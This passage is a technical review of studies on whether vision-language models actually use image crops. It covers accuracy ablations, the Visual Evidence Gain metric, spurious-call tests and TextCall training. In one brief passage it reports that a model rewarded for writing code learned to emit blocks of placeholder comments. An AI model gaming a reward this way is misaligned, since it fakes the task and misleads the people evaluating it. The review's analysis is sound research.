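If the improvement in direct accuracy doesn't depend on learning to crop, training without a crop tool should produce it too. Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4% when trained without the tool and 63.6% when trained with it. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 67.8% and 68.1%, though the paper's separate table of confidence intervals gives 69.3% for the latter. Over all of training, the two versions differed by less than 2 points on average.

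When the models trained without the tool were later given access to it, Qwen2.5-VL had almost stopped calling it, and both its corrections and its mistakes after a call fell close to zero. Training with the tool taught Qwen2.5-VL something about cropping, since the version trained that way kept making calls that corrected answers while the harm from its calls fell.

Qwen3-VL changed in much the same way whether or not it had the tool during training. In both cases, it made fewer corrections and fewer mistakes after a call. This similarity weakens the case that tool training taught it to handle crops more safely, because a model that becomes more reliable on the questions themselves will also be less likely to give a wrong answer after a bad crop.

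Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learn to coexist with the tool but don't master it. Their evidence supports this for the training they tried, but other training may do better. Mini-o3 has the same base model but was trained for long searches. Its gain from the tool on VisualProbe is far larger than the 2-point average gap for Ma and colleagues' model. Part of that difference could come from the benchmarks and from the unfamiliar prompt Mini-o3 received for direct answering.

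### The cost of describing a tool

Ma and colleagues also tested the models, before any of this training, with the tool description in the prompt but with calls forbidden.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-VL accuracy (%) | Qwen3-VL accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No tool description | 48.4 | 53.0 |
| Description shown, calls forbidden | 42.6 | 40.0 |
| Description shown, calls allowed | 42.2 | 61.2 |

Qwen2.5-VL lost 5.8 points when given only the tool's description, compared with 6.2 points when given a working tool. Its initial deficit therefore had little to do with what the crops showed. The loss was 14.2 points on VisualProbe's easy level but only 3.7 on V*.

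Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell by 13.0 points on average and by 25.6 points on V*, from 82.7% to 57.1%. Since it had already learned to use this tool, it may have produced calls that the test didn't allow, but Ma and colleagues don't report what it wrote instead of an answer.

Qwen3-VL scores 8.2 points higher with a working tool than when it answers directly without the tool description. If the baseline kept the description but banned calls, the prompts would be more alike, but the tool would appear to add 21.2 points, and most of that gain would come from lifting the ban. Ma and colleagues therefore use direct answering without the description as their baseline.

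### Questions that stay wrong

To find out why the tool didn't fix more failures, Ma and colleagues examined questions from V*, HR-Bench 4K and VisualProbe's hard level that Qwen2.5-VL had answered incorrectly without the tool both before and after training. The trained model also got 370 of these wrong when it had the tool. It made no call on 271 of them, and called the tool but still failed on the other 99.

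Two of the researchers labelled all 99 failures with a call and a random sample of 100 without one:

| Failure | Human judgement | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No call (sample of 100) | The model should have called | 82 |
| No call (sample of 100) | Not clearly a missed call | 18 |
| Call made (all 99) | The crop was wrong | 52 |
| Call made (all 99) | The crop was right, but the answer was wrong | 37 |
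| Call made (all 99) | The crop was right, but the target was still hard to make out | 10 |

If the sample is representative, about 222 of the 370 failures (60%) were missed opportunities to crop. Wrong crops account for 14% and misused good crops for 10%. DeepEyes has a different problem on V*, where it usually crops but its answer doesn't depend on the result.

Another 222 calls would not necessarily have produced 222 more correct answers. When the model did call the tool on such questions, more than half of its crops were wrong, and it often answered incorrectly even with a good one. In the 37 cases with a right crop and a wrong answer, people judged that the crop contained enough evidence to answer, so better box coordinates alone would not have fixed these answers.

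These proportions apply to one model and, by design, only to the failures that neither training nor the tool had fixed, so they shouldn't be read as rates for all of its mistakes.

### Useful crops on a small share of answers

Ma and colleagues then examined all 269 cases in which the final version of either model answered wrongly without the tool and correctly after a call. Two PhD students and Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each call had helped, and a call passed only if both the students and Gemini approved it. The pass rate was 63.4% for Qwen2.5-VL (52 of 82) and 93.0% for Qwen3-VL (174 of 187).

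The judges could see the correct answer and the model's response, which may have made a crop look more helpful than it was. Even so, the check makes it unlikely that most of these corrections happened only because the prompt changed, particularly for Qwen3-VL. Qwen2.5-VL's remaining 30 corrections are more doubtful. The call itself or the new prompt may have changed its answers, or the judges may have disagreed.

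These high rates need not conflict with Hou and colleagues' finding that only 43% to 57% of correct answers on V* came with a relevant crop, because the two studies measured different groups of answers. Hou and colleagues included every correct answer, and the model may have been able to give most of those without the tool. Ma and colleagues checked only the answers that changed from wrong to right after a call. The six benchmarks contain about 2,300 questions, so these corrections make up roughly 5% of Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers and 11% of Qwen3-VL's.

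In the earlier example, the model gives 66 correct answers with the tool. It would have got 56 of these right without the tool. The other 10 were corrections, 8 made after a call and 2 without one. Suppose the crop was useful for 7 of the 8 corrections made after a call, but for only 24 of the 56 answers the model would have got right anyway. Then 88% of the corrections made after a call would pass Ma and colleagues' check, but 47% of all correct answers (31 of 66) would have a useful crop.

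We should expect this pattern. A crop of the wrong place rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one, so few bad crops are among the corrections. If the model can already answer from the full photograph, the rollout usually still counts as correct despite a bad crop.

The studies also tested different models. Hou and colleagues measured their low rates on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. Qwen3-VL-8B did much better in Li and colleagues' check against hand-drawn boxes, so there is much less conflict to explain for that model.

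A model may use helpful information from a crop to answer a question it could have answered without the crop. Guo and colleagues had a judge model, Qwen3-VL-30B, look for rollouts in which the tool returned new and correct information that the agent then used, and they checked a random 40% of the judge's labels by hand. Without their tools, DeepEyesV2 could answer 59.7% of the questions in these rollouts and Thyme could answer 79.4%. These figures cover charts, text and mathematics as well as photographs, and some of Thyme's categories contain few calls.

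Guo and colleagues found that 93% of the questions DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96% of those Thyme solved, were also solvable without them across all their benchmarks. This overstates how little the tools added, because a question counted as solvable if either the same agent with its tools forbidden or a separate model trained to reason only in text got it right, which gave two chances for a lucky answer.

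Some calls could not have supplied anything new. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, an agent had to say what a glove was made of. It wrote code that displayed the original photograph again, without cropping or enlarging it, and then answered. A text-only model got the same question right on its first attempt.

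## Measuring the effect of a single crop

When a model answers correctly both with and without its tool, comparing accuracy can't show whether it used the crop. Wang and colleagues designed Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) to measure how much more a single real crop moves the model towards the correct option than an irrelevant crop does at the same step. VEG uses probabilities, so it can detect when a crop makes the model more confident in its answer without changing that answer.

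### How VEG works

For one call on a multiple-choice question, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model normally and stop it just before the call, at the end of the reasoning that leads up to it.
2. Force an answer by adding the marker that opens the model's final answer. Read the probability of each option letter as the next token, and rescale these so that they add up to 1. The gap, g, is the probability of the correct option minus that of its strongest rival.
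3. Let the call go through, return the real crop, and force an answer again.
4. Go back and repeat the same call, but return a crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. Do this with three such crops and average the results.
5. Subtract the rise in the gap after the irrelevant crops from the rise after the real one.

The gap runs from −1, when the model is certain of one wrong option, to 1, when it is certain of the correct one. The gap before the call cancels out of the subtraction:

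VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_irrelevant − g_before) = g_real − g_irrelevant.

Here is an invented example using the dog by the fountain. Before the call, the model gives the correct colour, "blue", a probability of 0.50 and "red" 0.30, so the gap is 0.20. The gap rises to 0.80 after the real crop, which shows the collar, but only to 0.35 after a crop of grass. The real crop added 0.60 and the grass crop added 0.15, so VEG is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45.

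A crop of grass can raise the gap because the call itself can influence the answer. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the full 0.60 to the collar crop. *TACO* (2026), a training method, makes this kind of comparison by checking whether a forced answer is right before and after the whole tool step, and states explicitly that the difference does not isolate the effect of the image. In VEG, the two forced answers follow the same earlier text and the same call, so only the returned image can make them differ.

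### Results on V*

Wang and colleagues report VEG in detail for three models. The first five rows below are averages over calls.

| Measure | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the gap after the real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Rise in the gap after an irrelevant crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| VEG | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| VEG in correct rollouts | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.28 |
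| VEG in wrong rollouts | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| Calls with VEG within 0.01 of zero | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Calls with VEG more than 0.1 from zero | 13% | 34% | 29% |

For DeepEyes, an irrelevant crop produced 87% of the rise that the real crop did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the call itself, but interrupting the model may also contribute. A model forced to answer just after writing that it will zoom in may give a worse answer than if it had never planned to crop. In *When Should a VLM Look?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a similar measure of their own has this problem. The problem doesn't affect VEG, because the gap before the call cancels out.

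Mini-o3's average VEG is almost the same as DeepEyes's, but its crops had much more influence. Most of DeepEyes's calls barely changed the gap, while Mini-o3's often raised or lowered it. In about 16% of Mini-o3's calls, the gap was more than 0.05 lower with the real crop than with the irrelevant crops, which pulled down the average.

Irrelevant crops did not change Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on average, so the model's collapse when every crop was random probably came less from immediate damage to its preference than from the repeated calls that followed.

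The averages varied little between runs. Over four runs, VEG averaged 0.063 for Mini-o3 (standard deviation 0.004) and 0.194 for Qwen3-VL-8B (standard deviation 0.018). The difference of 0.01 between DeepEyes and Mini-o3 is too small to rank them, especially as DeepEyes made only 154 calls.

Calculating VEG requires a model's token probabilities, so Wang and colleagues could not measure it for closed models such as o3. Larger models may depend more on their crops. In Chen and colleagues' black-image test on VisualNeedle, accuracy fell from 56% to 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 48% to 13% for Gemini 3 Flash.

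### Calls made when the model is already sure

A crop can't add much if the model already strongly favours the correct option. Wang and colleagues describe a call as saturated if the gap before it is above 0.95. If the model strongly favours a wrong option instead, the gap is close to −1 and the call is not saturated.

| Model | Saturated calls (%) | Mean VEG, saturated | Mean VEG, not saturated |
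|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 37 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mini-o3 | 21 | about 0 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64 | about 0 | 0.55 |

Qwen3-VL-8B's overall average VEG of 0.198 obscures how heavily the model relies on its crops when it is not already confident. It made nearly two-thirds of its calls when it was already confident, and the average VEG for those calls was about zero. For the other calls, the average was 0.55.

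These figures also help explain why random crops didn't change DeepEyes's accuracy. The model was not yet confident before 98 of its 154 calls, and in about 72 of those 98, VEG was within 0.01 of zero. So confidence before the call can't be the whole explanation, unless forcing an answer made DeepEyes's confidence appear much lower than it was.

VEG can be large even under saturation, although Wang and colleagues argue that saturation forces it close to zero. The real crop can add no more than 0.05 to a gap above 0.95, but an irrelevant crop could still lower the gap a lot, which would make VEG large. Peng and colleagues report such a case, with a question about the colour of a shovel. The model gave the correct colour a probability of 0.97 both before the call and after the real crop, but only 0.76 on average after irrelevant crops. Qwen3-VL-8B's near-zero average VEG therefore means that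 irrelevant crops usually didn't lower its confidence much.

A model that is already sure of its answer may zoom in simply to check it. Suppose a model is 98% sure in each of 100 rollouts, zooms in every time, and its initial answer is right in 98 of them. The crop adds nothing in those 98 but may correct a mistake in the other 2. The decision to zoom was equally reasonable in all 100, because the model couldn't know which answers were wrong. But only the 98 redundant checks count as saturated, so checking looks useless when only saturated calls are considered. Peng and colleagues note that their measure penalises confirmatory looks, and that they did not test whether such looks make a model more robust on unfamiliar images.

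Some models keep cropping after they become sure. Wang and colleagues call this over-extension and count it only when the model was not sure before its first call. All of Qwen3-VL-8B's over-extended calls were its second or third in a rollout, while Mini-o3's were spread across positions. DeepEyes never made a second round of calls.

Mini-o3's later crops helped less. Its average VEG fell from 0.104 for the first call to 0.070 for the second, 0.032 for the third and 0.011 for the fourth and later ones. The decline was similar among unsaturated calls, so saturation doesn't explain it. But rollouts that reach a fourth call probably involve harder questions, so the figures don't show that a fourth crop would help less than a first one on the same question. Among Qwen3-VL-8B's unsaturated calls, VEG stayed high for the first three, at 0.63, 0.57 and 0.50, although the last figure comes from only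 seven calls.

### Two tests for each call

Peng and colleagues combine the before-and-after comparison with the irrelevant-crop comparison, using the probability of the correct option instead of the gap. They count a call as needed if the real crop raises this probability by more than 0.05 from its value before the call. They count the crop as used if the probability after it is more than 0.05 higher than the average after three random patches of the same size. They publish one example of each combination of needed or not and used or not, all from the model they started training from.

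| Example | Before the call | After random patches | After the real crop | Needed | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which side of a dog a cart is on | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.85 | yes | yes |
| A case where random patches helped more | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.88 | yes | no |
| Colour of a shovel | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 | no | yes |
| Which side of a boat a man is on | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.18 | no | no |

In the boat example, the question was about a man in green shorts, but the crop showed the boat without him. The model favoured the correct answer before the crop. Afterwards, it reasoned that no such man existed and answered wrongly. A crop counts as "used" here only if it helped, so this call fails the test even though the crop clearly affected the model.

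Peng and colleagues label a tool call spurious if it fails either test. They measured the share of spurious calls for seven released models, five of which appear below.

| Model | V* (%) | HR-Bench 4K (%) | HR-Bench 8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 87.4 | 83.6 | 82.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 68.1 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 51.3 | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| Mini-o3 | 40.7 | 50.5 | 51.0 |
| Thyme | 36.1 | 77.2 | 75.3 |

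The DeepEyes result agrees well with the VEG measurements, in which roughly nine in ten of DeepEyes's calls on V* were either saturated or no more helpful than an irrelevant crop. Thyme's low rate on V* means little because the model averaged only 0.14 calls per question.

The two studies agree less about Mini-o3. On V*, 59% of its calls passed both of Peng and colleagues' tests, but Wang and colleagues' figures imply that at most about 55% had a VEG above even 0.01. Wang and colleagues sampled Mini-o3's output at temperature 1.0, while Peng and colleagues always took the most probable token.

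Peng and colleagues checked whether these changes in probability also change the models' answers. For 1,835 calls on V* by the seven models, they replaced the real crop with each of three random patches and had the model answer again. The answer changed in 33.3% of trials for calls that had passed both tests, compared with 2.0% for calls that had failed both. For needed calls whose crop the model had not used, it changed in 2.2%. A before-and-after comparison would have credited these calls, although the content of the crop almost never affected the answer. Peng and colleagues describe this result as corroboration, not an independent test, because it uses the same random patches.

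The choice of irrelevant image matters somewhat. A random patch may contain the target, which makes the real crop look less useful than it was. When Peng and colleagues instead used a plain grey patch, the verdict on whether the model had used the crop stayed the same for 90.0% of calls on V*, compared with 88.5% when they used a blurred copy of the real crop. A blurred crop still shows colours and layout, so it can help answer questions that don't depend on fine detail.

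### Four kinds of rollout

Wang and colleagues used VEG to sort whole rollouts into four groups. Their rule applies these tests in order:

1. If the model made no call, the rollout is No-call.
2. If the gap before the first call was above 0.95, or no crop in the rollout had a VEG of at least 0.01, it is Calling Without Looking.
3. If the model kept calling after it became sure, or reached the limit of 12 calls, it is Looking Without Planning.
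4. Otherwise, it is Calibrated.

The table gives each group's share of the V* rollouts in percent.

| Group | DeepEyes | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Mini-o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-call | 19.4 | 13.1 | 5.2 | 10.5 |
| Calling Without Looking | 72.8 | 58.6 | 70.7 | 34.6 |
| Looking Without Planning | 0.0 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| Calibrated | 7.9 | 24.1 | 20.9 | 45.0 |

Wang and colleagues interpret Calling Without Looking as calls whose crops had no causal effect on the answer, and suspect outcome-only rewards as a cause. By this measure, about 7 in 10 rollouts from both DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B involved calls without causal use. But the group combines two different situations, and the models reach it in different ways. The published counts of saturated first calls make it possible to separate them:

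| Model | Calling Without Looking | Already sure before the first call | Not sure, but no crop helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 139 | 56 | 83 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 135 | 125 | 10 |
| Mini-o3 | 66 | 39 | 27 |

Qwen3-VL-8B is in this group almost entirely because it crops when its confidence is already high, which may be harmless checking. DeepEyes is in the group mostly because its confidence was low and the crop didn't help.

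The group's name is also misleading for crops that did harm. A crop that moves the model away from the correct option has a negative VEG, so it falls below 0.01 and counts as though the model hadn't looked, even though the model used it. In the last column, this was true of about 7 of DeepEyes's 83 rollouts and at least 4 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 10. In Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong rollouts, even the most favourable crop had an average VEG of −0.43.

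To check the groups, Wang and colleagues looked for explicit answers in the reasoning before the call. The model had already stated its final answer in about 58% of Calling Without Looking rollouts, compared with about 28% of Calibrated ones.

They treat this as independent evidence, but it overlaps with the sorting rule. The first forced answer comes directly after the same reasoning, and a model that has just written "the answer is blue" is likely to repeat it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models reading a finished chain of reasoning tend to copy any answer stated in the text instead of working through the steps again. An early answer would therefore tend to raise the gap and place the rollout in this group. The model could still be making a real check, since a person might also say "I think it's blue" before taking a closer look.

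### How the accuracy gain divides among the groups

The tool's overall gain over direct answering is the sum of the groups' contributions:

gain = sum over groups of (share of rollouts × mean gain in that group).

For Qwen3-VL-8B, 20.9% of rollouts were Calibrated, and accuracy on those questions was 36.2 points higher than with direct answering. The group therefore contributed 0.209 × 36.2 = 7.6 points. The table gives each group's contribution on V* in points.

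| Group | DeepEyes | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Mini-o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-call | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Calling Without Looking | −0.5 | +2.0 | −0.2 | +1.9 |
| Looking Without Planning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Calibrated | +0.5 | +3.5 | +7.6 | +3.3 |
| Total | 0.0 | +4.4 | +6.9 | +5.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a Calibrated minority produces most of the gain. This describes Qwen3-VL-8B well, since Calibrated rollouts are a fifth of its total and account for all of its gain. It describes Mini-o3 much less well, since that model's accuracy rose by 7.3 points in Calibrated rollouts but also by 5.5 points in Calling Without Looking and 5.9 in Looking Without Planning. Mini-o3's Calibrated group contributes most mainly because it is the largest.

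Mini-o3's gain in Calling Without Looking also does not fit easily with the interpretation that its crops had no effect there. Wang and colleagues point out that the direct answers come from separate rollouts, so the model may be sure of its answer in one and wrong in the other. The change of prompt could also contribute to the gain.

A more basic problem is that Wang and colleagues sort rollouts by how far the model moved towards the correct answer, then compare accuracy between the groups. This would concentrate some of the gains in the Calibrated group even if crops contributed nothing. Suppose a model can only guess on certain questions, with or without the tool. Some of its crops will shift it towards the correct option by chance. Those rollouts can count as Calibrated, and they will be right more often than the direct answers. Crops that shift it away will put rollouts in Calling Without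 Looking, where the tool will seem to do harm. The two effects cancel out, leaving no overall gain. DeepEyes shows this pattern, with +0.5 and −0.5, although each figure represents a single question.

Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this problem circular analysis, which includes splitting data by a criterion inherently related to the outcome. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* warns that splitting an experiment's data by something measured after the treatment can bias estimates of the treatment's effect. VEG is measured after the treatment, since it doesn't exist until the model has used the tool.

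Circularity alone probably can't explain Qwen3-VL-8B's result. Its overall gain of 6.9 points doesn't depend on the sorting, and little of it could have come from questions the model already answered with high confidence. A cleaner test would sort the questions by VEG in one set of rollouts and measure the gain in a new set. Another would sort them by how much the crop changed the model's preferences in any direction, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

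To test whether the result depends on their thresholds, Wang and colleagues varied the cut-off for being sure from 0.80 to 0.99 and the minimum useful VEG from 0.005 to 0.05, one at a time. The share of Calling Without Looking stayed between 72% and 74% for DeepEyes and between 66% and 72% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but ranged from 30% to 45% for Mini-o3. The Calibrated contribution stayed between 7.4 and 7.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. For Mini-o3 it ranged from 2.0 points, well under half of the total gain, to 3.7 points. These checks don't address circularity, because every version of the rule uses the correct answer.

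The results on HR-Bench 4K were broadly similar. Calling Without Looking made up 85.6% of DeepEyes's rollouts, 58.4% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 25.8% of Mini-o3's. Calibrated rollouts contributed 4.4 points of Qwen3-VL-8B's 5.0-point gain and 3.4 points of Mini-o3's 4.8-point gain. But Qwen3-VL-8B's average VEG was only 0.036, compared with 0.198 on V*, so the influence of its crops depends a good deal on the benchmark. Its No-call rollouts also contributed 1.4 points, which must reflect the prompt or chance because those rollouts had no crops.

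### Forced answers and free reasoning

VEG measures the model's preference among answers immediately after it receives a crop. Normally, the model would first write about what it sees, and that reasoning could change its answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that VEG doesn't capture a call's full effect on a freely written answer, but they argue that the model chooses its answer from these same probabilities whenever it reaches the answer marker on its own.

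Wang and Zhu (2026, *The Detection-Extraction Gap*) show how much a forced answer can miss in text-only models. They cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after the first tenth on 500 mathematics problems. When allowed to continue freely, the model reached the correct answer in at least six of eight attempts on 70% of the problems, but when forced to answer immediately, it was right on only 34%. The difference almost disappeared once the model had completed 70% of its reasoning.

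The problem may be smaller on V*, where many questions only require the model to recognise a colour or material. It should matter more when the model has to combine evidence. If one crop shows the dog and a second shows the fountain, the first may have almost no VEG, even though the model needs both crops to work out where the dog is relative to the fountain. Peng and colleagues caution that the values of separate calls don't add up to the value of the whole rollout.

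Wang and colleagues also adapted VEG to VisualProbe's open-ended questions. Since there are no answer options, they measured how much the real crop raised the correct answer's average log-probability per token, compared with an irrelevant crop. The table gives medians in nats, the natural unit for log-probabilities.

| Model | Correct rollouts | Wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | +0.001 | −0.033 |
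| Mini-o3 | +0.012 | −0.165 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.017 | −0.416 |

Wang and colleagues find the same general pattern as on V*, and the difference between correct and wrong rollouts is widest in Qwen3-VL-8B. But the positive medians are very small. An increase of 0.017 nats raises a token's probability by less than 2% of its previous value. For individual calls on open-ended questions, Peng and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.44 nats to keep the share of irrelevant patches that pass as useful crops to at most 3%.

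Mini-o3's median is especially surprising because the tool raised its accuracy on VisualProbe by 21 points. A small share of very useful crops could produce that gain without moving the median. The forced answer could also leave out much of what the model works out after seeing the crop.

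## Training models that never see the crop

A model may lose accuracy when a test corrupts its crops only because it was trained with real ones. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem in August 2026 by training a model without ever giving it a crop, then testing it without crops too.

In their method, TextCall, the model writes its reasoning and a complete tool call as usual, but receives the text "[Image output skipped]" instead of the crop. In the park example, it might write that the dog is just right of centre, request an enlargement of that area, receive the placeholder, and then name the colour of the collar. The original photograph stays in its context, so it can still look at the collar.

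Shao and colleagues hypothesize that the useful part of a call is its text, which specifies where to look and what to look for, and that the returned image is mostly redundant.

### The matched runs

The training examples came from *DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 write rollouts with working tools and kept only those with error-free code and a correct answer. Shao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reproduce these rollouts and another to reproduce the same rollouts with every returned image replaced by the placeholder. They ran this comparison once with 9,500 examples, adjusting a small set of added weights, and once with 65,000, adjusting the whole model.

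The table gives accuracy in percent. MMStar is a general test of image understanding, and CV-Bench tests spatial judgements in two and three dimensions.

| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | MMStar | CV-Bench 2D | CV-Bench 3D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answering | 80.6 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 62.8 | 75.5 | 84.8 | 73.9 |
| Untrained, with tools | 62.8 | 54.8 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 70.5 | 68.7 | 60.8 |
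| Real crops, 9,500 examples | 71.7 | 63.0 | 54.0 | 56.2 | 74.5 | 66.9 | 64.4 |
| TextCall, 9,500 examples | 77.0 | 71.5 | 67.0 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
| Real crops, 65,000 examples | 78.5 | 69.3 | 64.4 | 61.3 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| TextCall, 65,000 examples | 78.0 | 73.1 | 67.5 | 62.7 | 72.3 | 73.7 | 71.2 |

When trained on 9,500 examples, TextCall answered 147 of V*'s 191 questions correctly, while the model that received crops answered 137. With 65,000 examples, TextCall answered 149 and the other model 150. TextCall's average score was higher at both sizes, so removing the crops did no visible harm. It is less clear whether removing them helped, because Shao and colleagues ran each version with a single random seed, and at the larger size most of TextCall's lead in the average comes from HR-Bench, which has few distinct images.

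The training data also make the contrast smaller than it sounds. Only 2,193 of the 9,500 examples contain a crop command. Much of the other code does calculations. When a tool returned only text, the two versions of an example are identical.

TextCall also learns indirectly from the crops. Shao and colleagues replaced only the cropped images in each rollout with a placeholder, so the reasoning after it still came from a model that had seen the crops. If that model saw an enlarged collar and wrote "the collar is blue", TextCall learns to write the same words from the full photograph alone, which trains it to read small details without a crop.

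### A comparison where tool training did not help

Shao and colleagues conclude that much of the gain from visual tools comes from the text of the call. In their main comparison, however, every trained version averaged less than the 73.9% that the untrained model scored when it answered directly.

Training recovered only part of what the model lost when it was put into the multi-turn tool format. The format lowered the untrained model's score by 13 points on average. Hong and colleagues saw a similar loss on V*, where the same model scored 78.5% directly and 63.9% with tools. Training on 65,000 examples recovered 9.0 of the 13 points with crops and 10.4 without them. Both trained models may simply have learned to work in the format while reading their answers from the original photograph, in which case we would expect the crops to make little difference.

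A published V* example supports the same conclusion. Asked the colour of a motorcyclist's helmet, TextCall crops the rider, receives the placeholder and answers "white". The coordinates can direct the model to the rider but don't contain the colour, so the model must have taken it from the original photograph or guessed.

The averages may also hide some benefit from crops. On V*'s 76 relative-position questions, the model trained on 65,000 examples with crops scored 57.9%, compared with 71.1% for the untrained model with tools. But the trained model's overall score implies that it got 106 of the 115 single-object questions right, or 92%, compared with 57% for the untrained model with tools. Tight crops suit these single-object questions best. Splitting TextCall's score the same way would show whether it can match that 92% without crops.

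The hypothesis would be better tested on a model whose tool training did improve its performance. Hong and colleagues' final DeepEyesV2 model, which receives real crops, averaged 75.1% on the six benchmarks when Shao and colleagues tested it. This is slightly above the base model's score when it answers directly and well above the scores of both versions Shao and colleagues trained. But DeepEyesV2 also had far more training, including reinforcement learning, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of crops until someone trains a TextCall counterpart on the same scale.

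TextCall takes 2.9 seconds per V* question, compared with 4.1 for real crops. Shao and colleagues recommend it as the default for tasks where the text captures the relevant evidence. But for this base model, answering directly was more accurate on average and needs no tool calls.

A test on a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, had a different result. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) gave the model the original image and records of earlier crop calls, with either the crop images or only the accompanying text. It concludes that both the presence of the crop images and their scale matter. However, it removed the images at test time, so the result has the ambiguity that TextCall avoids.

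### Reinforcement learning with and without the image

Shao and colleagues next applied GRPO to both models trained on 65,000 examples, using the same settings. The reward weighted correct answers at 80% and correct format at 20%, with no bonus for calling a tool.

The model that received crops had stopped calling tools by step 300. At step 800 its call rate was 0% on all six benchmarks. TextCall also stopped calling tools at step 200, but its call rate had recovered by step 400, and at step 800 it called a tool on 75% of questions.

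A TextCall call returns no visual information, so the 75% isn't evidence of better tool use. The calls also didn't clearly improve accuracy. At step 800, TextCall scored higher than the model that had stopped calling tools on V* (81.7% vs. 75.4%) but lower on HR-Bench 4K (73.9% vs. 76.6%). TextCall's six-benchmark average fell from 71.2% before reinforcement learning to 69.3% after it, mostly because of a 17-point drop on CV-Bench 3D, where it called a tool on nearly every question.

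Other models have also abandoned their tools when rewarded only for the answer. Hong and colleagues saw this when they applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-VL. After they added a bonus for writing code, the model ended up writing one block per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. Shao and colleagues suggest that their model stopped using its tool because answering directly was simpler and earned the same reward. It is unclear why TextCall kept calling its tool. Perhaps an empty result does less harm than a misleading crop, so there was less pressure to stop. TextCall may also have been gradually stopping, since its average call rate fell from 83% to 75% between steps 700 and 800, and its rate on HR-Bench 4K fell from 80% to 59%.

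### What the text of a call contains

To find out how much information the call text holds, Shao and colleagues took 1,000 of the training rollouts, half on perception and half on computation. They gave a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, each rollout's question with different sets of added material. The call text was the first block of reasoning and the cropping or zooming code, without any tool output, later reasoning or final answer.

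| The judge receives | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 51.2 |
| Question and image | 73.5 |
| Question and call text | 73.1 |
| Question, image and call text | 79.4 |

The difference between image and call text is 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.2 points in favour of the image to 2.4 in favour of the text. But the two are not interchangeable, because on 21% of the questions the judge was right with one and wrong with the other, and these cases split almost evenly between the two. Giving the judge both added 28.2 points over giving it the question alone. Of those points, only the image could supply 6.3, only the text could supply 5.9, and either could supply the remaining 16.0.

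Shao and colleagues describe the audit in their introduction as a comparison between the call text and the returned image, but their appendix shows that the judge received the original image. No condition included a crop, so the audit can't show that call text replaces one.

The call text can also contain the answer, because the models that wrote it were looking at the photograph and could describe what they saw in their first block of reasoning. If the reasoning included "the dog by the fountain has a blue collar, so I'll zoom in to confirm", the judge could answer without any image. Shao and colleagues checked for this only in the code, where the final answer appeared in 5 of the 1,000 rollouts. They didn't check the reasoning, where an observation is much more likely to appear.

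Hong and colleagues' two published case studies suggest that such descriptions are common. In both, DeepEyesV2 begins its first block of reasoning by describing the image, for example as a collection of cards with various characters. Two outputs from the trained model can't show how often the training rollouts included such descriptions. But the judge gained 22 points from the call text without seeing an image, and some of that gain probably came from observations already written in the text. For the computation questions, the first block may also have included part of the solution.

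### Removing the reasoning or the code

Shao and colleagues also trained versions of TextCall on the 9,500 examples with parts of the call text missing. The last row below shows the untrained model from the first table.

| Training text | V* (%) | HR-Bench 4K (%) | CV-Bench 2D (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and code | 77.0 | 71.5 | 70.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning only | 67.0 | 72.1 | 59.8 | 66.3 |
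| Code only | 64.9 | 65.5 | 55.1 | 61.8 |
| Neither | 79.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 71.6 |
| No training, direct answering | 80.6 | 71.3 | 75.5 | 75.8 |

In the first three rows alone, both parts seem to matter. Removing the reasoning lowers the score by 11.3 points on average, and removing the code lowers it by 6.8. Shao and colleagues infer that the reasoning explains why a region matters and the code links that explanation to a place in the image.

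The fourth row undermines this. A model trained on empty reasoning and code that does nothing came within 1.5 points of the full version, and beat it on V* and HR-Bench 4K. Shao and colleagues' explanation is that this model learned nothing from the calls and fell back on the base model's ability to answer directly. That is plausible, but the full version may owe its accuracy to the same ability. A simpler reading of the table is that training on half a call disrupts the model, while training on a whole call or an empty one mostly has little effect. The full version's 7.7-point lead over the empty one on CV-Bench 2D is the best evidence here that the text contributes something, although both score below the untrained model.

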